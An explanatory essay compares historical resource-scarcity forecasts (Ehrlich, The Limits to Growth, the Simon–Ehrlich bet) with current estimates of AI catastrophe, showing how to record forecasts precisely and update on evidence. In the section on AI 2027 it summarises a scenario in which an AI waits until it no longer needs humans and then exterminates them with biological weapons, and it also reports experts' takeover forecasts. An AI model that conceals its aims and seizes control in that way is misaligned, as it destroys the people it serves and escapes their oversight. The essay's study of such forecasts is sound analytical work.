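# What the resource-scarcity forecasting debates teach about judging long-range claims of AI catastrophe

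## The resource debates and today's AI claims

For more than two centuries, writers have disagreed about whether growing populations and industry would outgrow the supply of food, fuel and minerals. A *scarcity pessimist* forecasts that limited resources or environmental capacity will cause serious harm within a stated or implied time. A *cornucopian* forecasts that human invention and markets will keep resources plentiful despite growth. Both camps made long-horizon claims, which are forecasts whose outcome becomes known only after many years, sometimes after the forecaster has died. Enough time has passed to check many of them.

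A similar argument is now under way about artificial intelligence. Some researchers put a probability of 10% or more on an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human control. Critics often reply that people have forecast doom before and been wrong. The resource debates are the best-documented case of this, so they can help readers assess how strong that reply is and how to judge a forecast that nobody can check for years.

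### Two centuries of argument over resources

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, opened the modern debate in 1798 with *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food supply grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so hunger and disease keep population down. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons raised a similar worry about fuel. *The Coal Question* argued that Britain would run short of cheap coal and lose its industrial lead, and that more efficient engines would bring the shortage sooner by making coal worth burning in more places.

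Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population had outgrown the food supply and that mass famine was close. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would end in collapse within about a century unless people chose to stop that growth. The peak-oil writers, from the geologist M. King Hubbert in 1956 to Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère in the 1990s, argued that oil output follows a roughly bell-shaped curve and starts to fall once about half of the recoverable oil has been extracted.

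On the other side, the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) that the labor and capital needed to produce a unit of most American raw materials had fallen since 1870, with timber the main exception. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, expected growth to slow on its own and to leave most of the world rich within two centuries. Julian Simon, who became the best-known cornucopian, at first recommended family-planning campaigns. He changed his mind after reading work by Simon Kuznets and Richard Easterlin, who saw no sign in the historical data that population growth held economies back. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to look for new deposits, better methods and substitutes. More recently, Bjørn Lomborg argued from official statistics that most environmental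 trends were improving, and Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley have priced commodities in hours of work and found that they get cheaper as population grows.

In the journal *Science* in 1980, Simon attacked inflated famine figures, and Ehrlich, with his wife Anne and two colleagues, replied that technology could not replace essential ecological systems. The two men also bet that year on the price of five metals over the next decade, and Simon won. The two sides would have moved closer if they had settled what kind of thing scarcity is. Economists such as Simon, Robert Solow and William Nordhaus thought it shifted with prices and technique, while many natural scientists saw it as a physical limit that a growing population must sooner or later hit.

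Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged 93, and his obituaries renewed the argument. He had never recanted, and said in 2015 that if he were writing the book then, his language would be even more apocalyptic.

### What AI researchers now claim

People in the AI industry call the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". The most widely quoted recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In early September 2026, Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Within a week, Shendruk (2026) quoted the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to attack the number, but restated the deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. Because a restatement can change a forecast this much, it is worth checking the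 original wording.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likened the warning to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison makes a fair point about what risks people tolerate, but it has no bearing on whether one in ten is the right number. Hubinger is not alone in his estimate, though. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

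Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, talks about AI takeover rather than extinction. He wrote in 2023 that AI systems might well take control without killing everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, according to Forbes Australia, he had told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This gives a clear time frame but a vague probability, since "high" could mean 15% to one listener and 60% to another.

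Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave the shortest horizon of all. In November 2026, responding to a forecast that AI systems would match the staff of AI laboratories during 2027, he put "maybe 20%" on AI misalignment disrupting ordinary life within a year. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage. His estimate covers death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war or the release of a biological weapon, so an AI catastrophe in the strict sense would make up only part of the 20%. The forecast's one large merit is that anyone can check it in November 2027.

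In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a series of conditional forecasts. He defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given companies' current safety efforts, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. He would put the chance at 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives reward. If those first AIs leave humanity alive, he sees a 30% chance that human potential will still be permanently damaged, whether by partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a plague or nuclear war along the way.

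The headline number depends on which outcomes are counted. The figures in Alexander's essay put the chance at 20% for elimination alone and 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) with the other permanent losses included. The sum treats wanting to eliminate humanity as doing it, which his definition comes close to implying. His time horizon is also loose. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and even odds that the point of no return will follow within ten years of that, with a one-in-four chance that the gap will exceed fifty years.

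Forecasters who make headlines are hardly a random sample of the field. The broadest evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest wave covers 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers date from 2024, and Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today.

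He may be right, but the two most recent survey waves do not establish a trend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the earlier wave, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The "over half" figure from a year later is compatible with almost no change.

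Neither of two newer surveys, both from 2026, replaces the earlier one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new poll favor slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, which a person could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. In a February 2026 survey, 59 respondents estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, giving a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. But they were attendees of a summit on existential security, and people who think the risk is negligible seldom go to such meetings.

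### What the skeptics say

The skeptics dispute these figures for different reasons, which call for different evidence. Shendruk objects that no data support the 10%. This is true in the sense that nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. But the same is true of any first-time event, so the objection applies as much to a confident 0.1% as to a confident 10%. It does justify asking each forecaster how they arrived at their number.

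Another group doubts the motives behind the warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls it a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Alexander replies by pointing to the backgrounds of the people who are worried. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about it. Most of the researchers in Grace's survey have no company to promote. This seems a strong answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincerity is weak evidence of accuracy, since Ehrlich also believed the forecasts he got wrong.

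Other skeptics think the danger itself is small or will be slow to arrive. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, says he is not worried. He also runs a $3 billion AI company, so the argument from motive can be made against skeptics as well as against those who warn of catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect the pace of change in people and institutions to determine its effects. Their position is the closest to the cornucopians' because it relies on society adapting as it goes.

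A last objection is to the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens extinction. A rival survey shows how much the form of the question can matter. In the summer of 2024, a University College London team polled 4,260 AI experts, according to Tech Brew (2025). One open-ended question asked what worried them most about AI. About 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. The two results can both be right, because a researcher may think extinction 10% likely and still worry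 most about misinformation, which is already here.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a probability should move. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, one chance for and three against. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one view than under another. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the same rule in symbols is:

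P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))

You can derive it by writing Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of the evidence, P(E), appears in both and cancels.

A single price change should alter a reader's estimate of scarcity without settling the question. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that copper is becoming scarcer, which is odds of 1 to 3. She thinks its price has an 80% chance of rising over the next decade if copper is becoming scarcer, and a 40% chance if it is not, since a boom or a war can also raise prices. If the price rises, the likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, the odds become 2 to 3, and her probability of scarcity rises to 40%. If the price falls, the ratio is 20/60 = 1/3, the odds become 1 to 9, and her probability drops to 10%.

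Even dramatic evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and doesn't change the odds, if it is equally probable under both views. Ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent under each view. The AI statements are far from independent, because Hubinger, Nanda, Christiano and Shlegeris work in one small field on much the same data and arguments. A reader who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and doubled the odds for each of the four would reach 16 to 9, or 64%, mostly by counting the same evidence four times.

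### The order of the procedure

A likelihood ratio means little while the claim is still vague, so the updating comes last:

1. Write the claim down: who forecasts what, by when, with what probability and on what conditions.
2. Choose a measure and a period.
3. Test what the claim assumes about substitution, invention and other adaptation.
4. Allow for the effect of the warning itself.
5. Treat tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss, separately.
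6. Decide how much past failed predictions count.
7. Score whatever has come due, and update the odds.

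## Writing down what was claimed

A usable record of a forecast has six entries: the event, the threshold at which it counts, the last date on which it can happen, the probability the forecaster gives it, the conditions that must hold for the forecast to apply, and the person or data source that both sides will accept to decide the outcome.

"Copper will run short" specifies only an event, and a vague one. In a complete version (again invented), a forecaster gives a 30% probability that copper's average price, adjusted for inflation, will be at least 50% higher in 2036 than in 2026, provided no world war interrupts trade. The forecaster also names the US Geological Survey's annual figures as the data for judging the result. Forecasters call rules for judging a result "resolution criteria" when they fix them in advance.

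It is best to copy the forecaster's own words first and leave blank whatever the forecaster left blank. Readers can fill the gaps later in a separate column, but anyone who already knows the outcome will be tempted to fill them to suit one side.

### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, opened with a prediction that is more complete than most.

| Entry | Ehrlich's wording in 1968 | A plain reading |
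|---|---|---|
| Event | People "starve to death" in famines; the world death rate rises | Two events, which could come apart |
| Threshold | "hundreds of millions"; a "substantial" rise | At least 200 million deaths; no figure for the rise |
| Date | "In the 1970's" | By the end of 1979 |
| Probability | "nothing can prevent" the rise | Close to 100% |
| Conditions | "in spite of any crash programs" | None |
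| Who decides | Blank | Blank |

Ehrlich was less definite further into the book. In the chapter on food he wrote that the exact scale of the famines was difficult to guess, "But there will be famines." American Vision, a Christian ministry, quotes another passage from the first edition, where he divided the experts into optimists and pessimists. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's", and he advised planning as if they were right. The book therefore contains a flat prediction with a number, another without one, and a planning assumption, and someone quoting Ehrlich can make him look reckless or fairly careful by choosing among them.

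Ehrlich also changed his claims in the revised edition of 1971. He replaced "the 1970's" with "the 1970s and 1980s" and raised his minimum for current deaths from 3.5 million in 1968 to ten million in each year of the 1970s. The new minimum implies at least 100 million deaths over the decade, the closest he came to a firm threshold. He left the line "the next nine years will probably tell the story" unchanged, which moved the deadline from about 1977 to about 1980.

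The famines of the 1970s were terrible, but far smaller than Ehrlich had predicted. Darrell (2011), in *Pure political smear from Walter Williams*, defended Ehrlich and listed the famines of 1968 to 1979, without sources, from Biafra in Nigeria to Bangladesh and Cambodia. Their tolls add up to between 4.5 and 5.3 million, roughly a fortieth of the 200 million in Ehrlich's forecast. Darrell left out another 30 million deaths that he attributed to China's Cultural Revolution. But *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (Herre, Samborska and colleagues, 2017) dates China's famine on that scale to 1958–62, before Ehrlich wrote. The Indian famine of 1876–78 killed about 6.1 million people, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Table of Historic Famines, 1870-2024* (2025), and Ehrlich's forecast would have required more than thirty famines of that size in ten years. Famines often killed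 over 10 million people a decade before 1950 and now kill one to two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

The number of deaths from starvation depends on what one attributes to hunger, because hungry people often die of an infection first, as Ehrlich himself pointed out. Current figures seem to differ for the same reason. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, in the newsletter Noahpinion, puts deaths from hunger and malnutrition at about 212,000 in 2019. A historian writing in The Conversation puts the deaths of young children from malnutrition at about 8,500 a day, which is 3.1 million a year and almost fifteen times as many. Even a generous count, which repeats Ehrlich's own figure of 3.5 million for 1968 in every year of the 1970s, gives 35 million deaths, less than a fifth of what he predicted.

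His second event, a rise in the world death rate, can be checked without deciding what caused it. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reports that the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 to 8.3 billion. Daily calories per person rose by more than a third from the 1960s, helped by the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution. Reason also reports that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The 8.2% matches the United Nations estimate for the whole world, so the comparison probably overstates the decline, though undernourishment did fall substantially.

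Some defenders say that the famines didn't happen because people heeded the warning. That is hard to reconcile with the conditions entry. Ehrlich allowed that dramatic programs could save many lives, but he said they would bring only a "stay of execution" and that no program could prevent the famines.

### Predictions and scenarios

Ehrlich made several more claims in 1969 and 1970, and people who quote them often drop the words that show what kind of claim each one was. The best known is that he would "take even money" that England would not exist in 2000. *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists* (spiked, 2023) places the remark at the end of a visit to London in 1969, while Ridley's *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy* dates it to 1970. Unusually for Ehrlich, the claim has a probability, 50%, as well as a date. But it doesn't specify what would count as England no longer existing, and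 he presumably didn't mean that the island would physically disappear. If a forecaster gives an event even odds and it doesn't happen, that counts against him much less than if he had said nothing could prevent it.

He did worse with another statement from 1970. The Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015) reports his warning that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant a complete breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. This is a flat prediction with a deadline of 1985, and it failed. When filmmakers asked him about his timetables 45 years later, he said they meant something "very, very different" to a person in his field than to everyone else. If so, the prediction never really had a date, but his readers in 1970 had no way of knowing that.

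In an April 1970 Playboy interview, he said that air pollution "could very easily lead to massive starvation in the United States" within two decades, perhaps within five years. "Could very easily" suggests a high probability but doesn't commit him to one, so the absence of American famine by 1990 doesn't strictly refute the claim. He also said that, at projected rates of consumption, "many of the important" resources would run out before 2050. That forecast is still open, although he didn't list the resources.

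The Pulitzer Center and Noahpinion both report that Ehrlich predicted 65 million Americans would starve in the 1980s. In the comments below Darrell's post, a reader named Alex Cull traced the number to "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", a short story in the form of a government report that Ehrlich wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970. In the story, a cabinet secretary informs the president on January 1, 2000 that famine killed 65 million Americans in the 1980s and that the population is down to 22.6 million. A blog comment is a weak source, but Cull worked from a reprint and gave page numbers that anyone can check.

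A piece like this is a scenario. It describes in detail what would follow from stated assumptions, and its author need not think that future the most likely one. Ehrlich's article "Eco-Catastrophe!" (1969), in which the oceans die in the summer of 1979, is also a scenario. The magazine spiked calls it both a scenario and a prediction in the same sentence.

*The Population Bomb* has three scenarios of its own, and Ehrlich introduced them as "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, a war with China over Southeast Asia ends with fallout killing more than 100 million Americans. In the second, a nuclear war in the early 1980s makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable, and cockroaches are the most intelligent survivors. The third is the cheerful one. The United States stops sending food to countries it considers beyond hope, the Pope approves contraception, and perhaps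 half a billion people starve before an international recovery plan begins in 1985. (Ehrlich called this a fifth of the world's population. It was closer to a seventh.)

James Hanley, who also commented on Darrell's post, noticed that the three stories differ only in how the disaster unfolds. All three include mass famine, and Ehrlich wrote that they showed the kinds of disasters that "will occur". The famine is therefore a prediction, even though the stories are labelled as scenarios. It would be unfair to score Ehrlich on the details the label covers, such as the cockroaches, the wars, the dates and the Pope. The same check works on any set of scenarios: anything that happens in all of them is either a stated assumption or a forecast, and a reader should find out which.

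### The World3 model

*The Limits to Growth* consists almost entirely of scenarios, but critics have often judged it as if it were a list of predictions. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, industrialists and officials. Their computer model, World3, was a more detailed successor to World2, which the engineer Jay Forrester had published a year earlier.

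World3 simulates the years 1900 to 2100 and follows five main variables: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Two feedback loops produce growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is used to build more factories. Other loops limit growth. When food per person falls, people die younger. Pollution also shortens lives and reduces harvests, but only after a delay, so industry can keep growing for years after it has emitted enough pollution to cause harm.

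In World3, depletion raises the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources. The share is 5% while most of the resource stock remains, 10% when half remains, and 50% when three-tenths remains. Capital used in mines and wells can't make goods or replace worn-out machines, and eventually investment in the model no longer covers depreciation. Industry then shrinks, and so does farming, which depends on industry for fertilizer and machinery.

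The standard run assumes that past relationships continue without any major change of policy. Because resources are depleted, industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century, and population peaks around 2030 and then falls as food and medical care decline. In case they had been too pessimistic about resources, the team then doubled the initial stock. Industry grew larger before it stopped growing, and this time pollution caused the collapse. With practically unlimited resources, pollution still ended growth. When the team added pollution controls, a shortage of farmland ended growth instead. Higher crop yields and better birth control delayed the end of growth but did not prevent it.

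Other runs avoid collapse. In these, people hold population steady from 1975, stop industrial capital from growing after 1985 or 1990, and use resources far more efficiently. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, shortages returned before 2100.

In every model run in *The Limits to Growth* without a deliberate halt to growth, growth ends before 2100, usually in a steep decline. The book forecasts a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity within a hundred years, so by 2072, if existing growth trends continue unchanged. The authors called this the most probable result but gave no numerical probability. They didn't specify how large a fall would count or who would judge whether the forecast came true, and they warned that the exact timing of events in a run meant little. *Reason* describes the book as projecting "imminent economic collapse", which puts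 the date wrong by decades.

### Did the book predict when minerals would run out?

The most common charge against *The Limits to Growth* is that it predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981, oil by 1992 and copper by 1993. Those years come from a table of reserve lives, and it is easy to reconstruct how the team calculated them.

Let *s* be the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, and let use grow at a rate *g* each year. Measured in units of today's annual use, consumption *t* years from now is e^(gt). Total consumption up to year *T* is the sum of this over time, (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The reserves run out when the total equals *s*, and solving for *T* gives:

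T = ln(1 + gs) / g

With a hundred years' supply and 3% growth, T = ln(4)/0.03, or 46 years. With five times the reserves, *s* is 500 and T = ln(16)/0.03, or 92 years. Five times as much ore lasts only twice as long because annual use keeps growing. The authors wanted readers to take this lesson from the table, and it is correct as arithmetic.

The table itself gave each mineral's life on three different assumptions. Here are three of its rows, with calendar years counted from 1972:

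| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 (1981) | 29 (2001) |
| Oil | 31 | 20 (1992) | 50 (2022) |
| Copper | 36 | 21 (1993) | 48 (2020) |

People who make the charge quote the middle column without its condition, that miners find nothing more while use keeps growing. The last column, which allows for more discoveries, shows that the authors did not believe this. They also did not build World3 on these figures. The model began with a single pooled resource equal to roughly 250 years' supply at 1970 rates. If use grew 3% a year, that stock would last 71 years, and twice as much would last 92.

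So the charge fails as stated, but the table still deserves criticism. The dates in the last column have passed for all three resources, and none has run out. Either reserves grew more than fivefold, use grew more slowly than the team projected, or both. A conditional forecast, one that says what happens if something else does, can't be wrong when its condition fails, but it is of little use for planning if the condition keeps failing.

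### Comparing World3 with what happened

Several researchers have since compared the model's curves with real data. In a 2008 paper, the Australian researcher Graham Turner checked three of the runs against figures for 1970 to 2000. He found that the world had followed the standard run much more closely than the runs with sweeping new technology or a deliberate halt to growth. He later extended the comparison to 2010, found a similar result, and warned that collapse might be near.

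Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, repeated the exercise in 2021 with four runs from a later version of the model. Two runs fitted the data best. In one, resources are double the original assumption and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technical progress turns the collapse into a milder decline. Growth stops in both within a decade or two of her paper, but until then the curves are too close together to distinguish using the data.

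Arjuna Nebel and colleagues went further in 2023 and adjusted World3's parameters to fit the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, with most of its peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen in 1972. But this doesn't show that the equations are right, because they were built to produce limits, and fitting the parameters to years of growth didn't change them.

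All three comparisons do little to distinguish the standard run from a forecast of endless growth, because up to the turning point both show much the same rise in population, output and food production. Suppose the standard run gave a 90% chance of the data Turner found, and a forecast of endless growth gave 85%. The likelihood ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, so a reader who began with a 25% belief in collapse should now be at 26%. Turner did not include endless growth among the curves on his chart, though his result does count against some other forecasts. The data don't fit Ehrlich's famines, and they would have looked quite different if population growth had stopped in 1975.

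The evidence will become much stronger once the forecasts diverge. Population peaks around 2030 in the standard run, but around 2080, at just over 10 billion, in the United Nations projection that Reason cites. A steep fall in population during the 2030s would be many times more probable under the standard run than under the United Nations projection, while another decade of growth would be strong evidence against the standard run.

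Critics thought they could settle the matter sooner by examining the equations. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), Nordhaus complained that Forrester had tested hardly any of World2's relationships against evidence. World2 had no continuing technical progress and no prices to shift people from scarce materials to plentiful ones. In the model, people also had more children as they grew richer, though the evidence pointed the other way. Nordhaus showed that reasonable changes to such assumptions eliminated the collapse. Not all of these criticisms apply to World3, in which birth rates fall as incomes rise. In 1992, after the sequel to *The Limits to Growth* was published, Nordhaus estimated that scarce resources and environmental damage would slow economic growth by a fraction of a percentage point a year but not reverse it.

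H. S. D. Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex tested the models in *Models of Doom* (1973). When they let the supply of usable resources and the control of pollution improve by one or two percent every year, the collapse no longer appeared in the runs. The MIT team had also tried better technology, but mostly as single steps, such as a large cut in pollution per unit of output in 1975. Exponential growth eventually overtakes a single improvement, while an improvement that compounds can keep up. The MIT team replied, correctly, that no one is entitled to assume endless exponential improvement on a finite planet, but the Sussex group needed it to last only a century or so. The crux seems to be how fast adaptation improves and for how long, because the answer would move both sides. Running World3 again can't settle this, since the model takes the answer as an input.

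### The cornucopians on the same form

Simon won his bet with Ehrlich on metal prices, for which they had written down all the terms. He was much less careful with journalists. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) quotes him telling the *San Francisco Chronicle* in 1995 that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved in the United States and in the world.

The word "every" means that a single worsening measure refutes the claim. But Simon gave no list of measures and no starting year. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider tried to supply the list by offering him a bet on 15 indicators, including carbon dioxide levels, temperature, arable land and sulfur dioxide emissions. He declined, comparing their offer to a bet on the condition of the track at the next Olympics, when he would bet on the athletes' performances.

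The analogy is good, and it is reasonable to care more about how people live than about the gases in the air, but it gives up part of the original claim. Simon had said "environmental" as well as "material", and in 1995 carbon dioxide was still rising, as it had for decades. Collins, who thinks Simon was mostly right about living standards, adds that runners might do better still on a well-kept track. Simon's two claims should therefore be recorded separately. He was broadly right about material welfare, but he overreached about the environment, about as plainly as Ehrlich did with "nothing can prevent".

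Simon also co-wrote one of the two most closely matched forecasts in the debate. In 1980 the US Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department published *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. It predicted that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically and more vulnerable to disruption. Simon and Kahn answered in 1984 with *The Resourceful Earth*. They copied the sentence, kept its condition and date, and reversed its predictions. They wrote that the world in 2000 would be less crowded "(though more populated)", less polluted, more stable ecologically and less vulnerable to disruptions in the supply of resources.

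The two forecasts shared a condition and a date, but neither set thresholds in its headline sentence, so there was no clear winner. By "crowded" *The Global 2000 Report* meant the number of people on the planet. Judging by their parenthesis, Simon and Kahn meant how cramped people feel, which depends on housing, roads and incomes. Both sides could therefore claim to be right in 2000. "Polluted" was also ambiguous, because by then the air had become cleaner in most rich cities and dirtier in many Asian ones, and the world was emitting more carbon dioxide.

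The numbers deeper in *Global 2000* are easier to judge. *Global 2000* projected a population of about 6.35 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It expected food prices to roughly double after inflation, but food was cheaper in 2000 than in 1970. It also relied on the biologist Thomas Lovejoy, who, according to Reason, estimated in 1979 that between a seventh and a fifth of global diversity could be gone by 2000. Recorded extinctions came nowhere near that, but most species have never been described, so no one can count the actual losses with confidence. The two books can best be compared on food, where Simon and Kahn were clearly more accurate.

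### AI 2027 and a skeptical forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most widely read scenario of AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander co-wrote it, and it describes, almost month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research and builds superhuman systems around the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and humans, or at least some of them, keep control. In the other, called "race," the AI waits until it no longer needs people, then kills nearly all of them in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons. Pinker (2026) quotes the "race" ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

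The table sets this ending beside the best-known skeptical position, from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

| Entry | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI exterminates humanity | AI transforms the economy and society slowly |
| Threshold | Nearly everyone dies; drones kill the survivors | Blank |
| Date | Mid-2030 in the story | Over decades |
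| Probability | Blank | Blank |
| Conditions | The company keeps racing after signs that its AI is misaligned | People and institutions adopt AI at about the pace of earlier technologies |
| Who decides | Blank | Blank |

The year in the title belongs to an earlier event, the arrival of the superhuman systems. According to Pinker, the authors called it their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and said that their medians were "somewhat longer". An invented forecast shows the difference. Suppose that somebody gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 9% to 2029, and divides the remainder among later years and never. The mode is 2027, because no other single year gets as much. The running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 28%. So if the systems are late, the authors will have missed their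 most likely year, but something they considered at least as likely as not will have happened. (They have since revised their dates.)

Pinker blurs this a little. He writes that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, then remarks that 2027 is "about six weeks from now", as if extinction were predicted for that year. But the passage he quotes at the top of his essay has people dying in 2030. He also takes Alexander's probability of extinction, between one in five and one in three, from separate essays. Those are real forecasts by one of the authors, but readers shouldn't enter them in the blank space for *AI 2027*, because it has five authors and two endings.

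The check used on Ehrlich's scenarios also works here. Both endings include AI that automates AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything, so this is what the authors were forecasting. They defined one early step quite closely, as AI that can do the coding work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. Extermination occurs in only one ending, and it is the only event for which "who decides" must stay blank, because nobody would be left to confirm the forecast.

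Narayanan and Kapoor's column has even more gaps. "Slowly" has no number attached, and almost any pace of change in the 2020s is compatible with effects that take decades. To their credit, they made some narrower predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction has a definite event and a fair comparison group, but no date, no probability and no figure for "meaningfully". They could complete it in one line by naming a public forecasting tournament, a margin of victory and a year.

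Pinker had a chance to settle terms like these when Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money in the autumn of 2026. He declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He may be right about debates, which reward quick speakers, but his objection doesn't apply to a written forecast with a date and a judge.

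## Choosing the measure and the period

Nobody can measure scarcity directly, so a forecast about it needs a proxy, such as a metal's price, and a start and end date. The choice of proxy or period can decide who wins. Several researchers have rerun the bet between Simon and Ehrlich with different dates, materials and corrections for inflation, and they disagree about who should have won.

### The bet of 1980

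After Ehrlich said he would take even money on the end of England, Simon responded with a challenge in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. He offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of "non-government-controlled raw materials" would not rise "in the long run" (quoted in Hannah Ritchie, *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades*, Our World in Data, 2025). His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year ahead.

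Ehrlich brought in two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. He wrote that they would "accept Simon's astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in", according to *ECON*, a 1997 mailing-list post that copies a *Wired* profile of Simon. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, which had all become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, on the grounds that the principle mattered more than the money. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, writing for Human Progress, point out that Ehrlich's group complained about the cut, though it later saved them more than $5,000.

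Ehrlich's group bought, on paper, $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 29, 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation with the US consumer price index. Simon would pay the difference if the metals had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they had become cheaper. Capitalism Magazine's *Reason vs Faith* (1998) quotes the journalist Ronald Bailey, who described this as a futures contract in which Simon promised to sell the metals in 1990 at 1980 prices. Simon took the larger risk, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. The bet would be canceled if the United States was at war on September 24, 1990.

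In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. The world's population had grown by more than 800 million during the bet.

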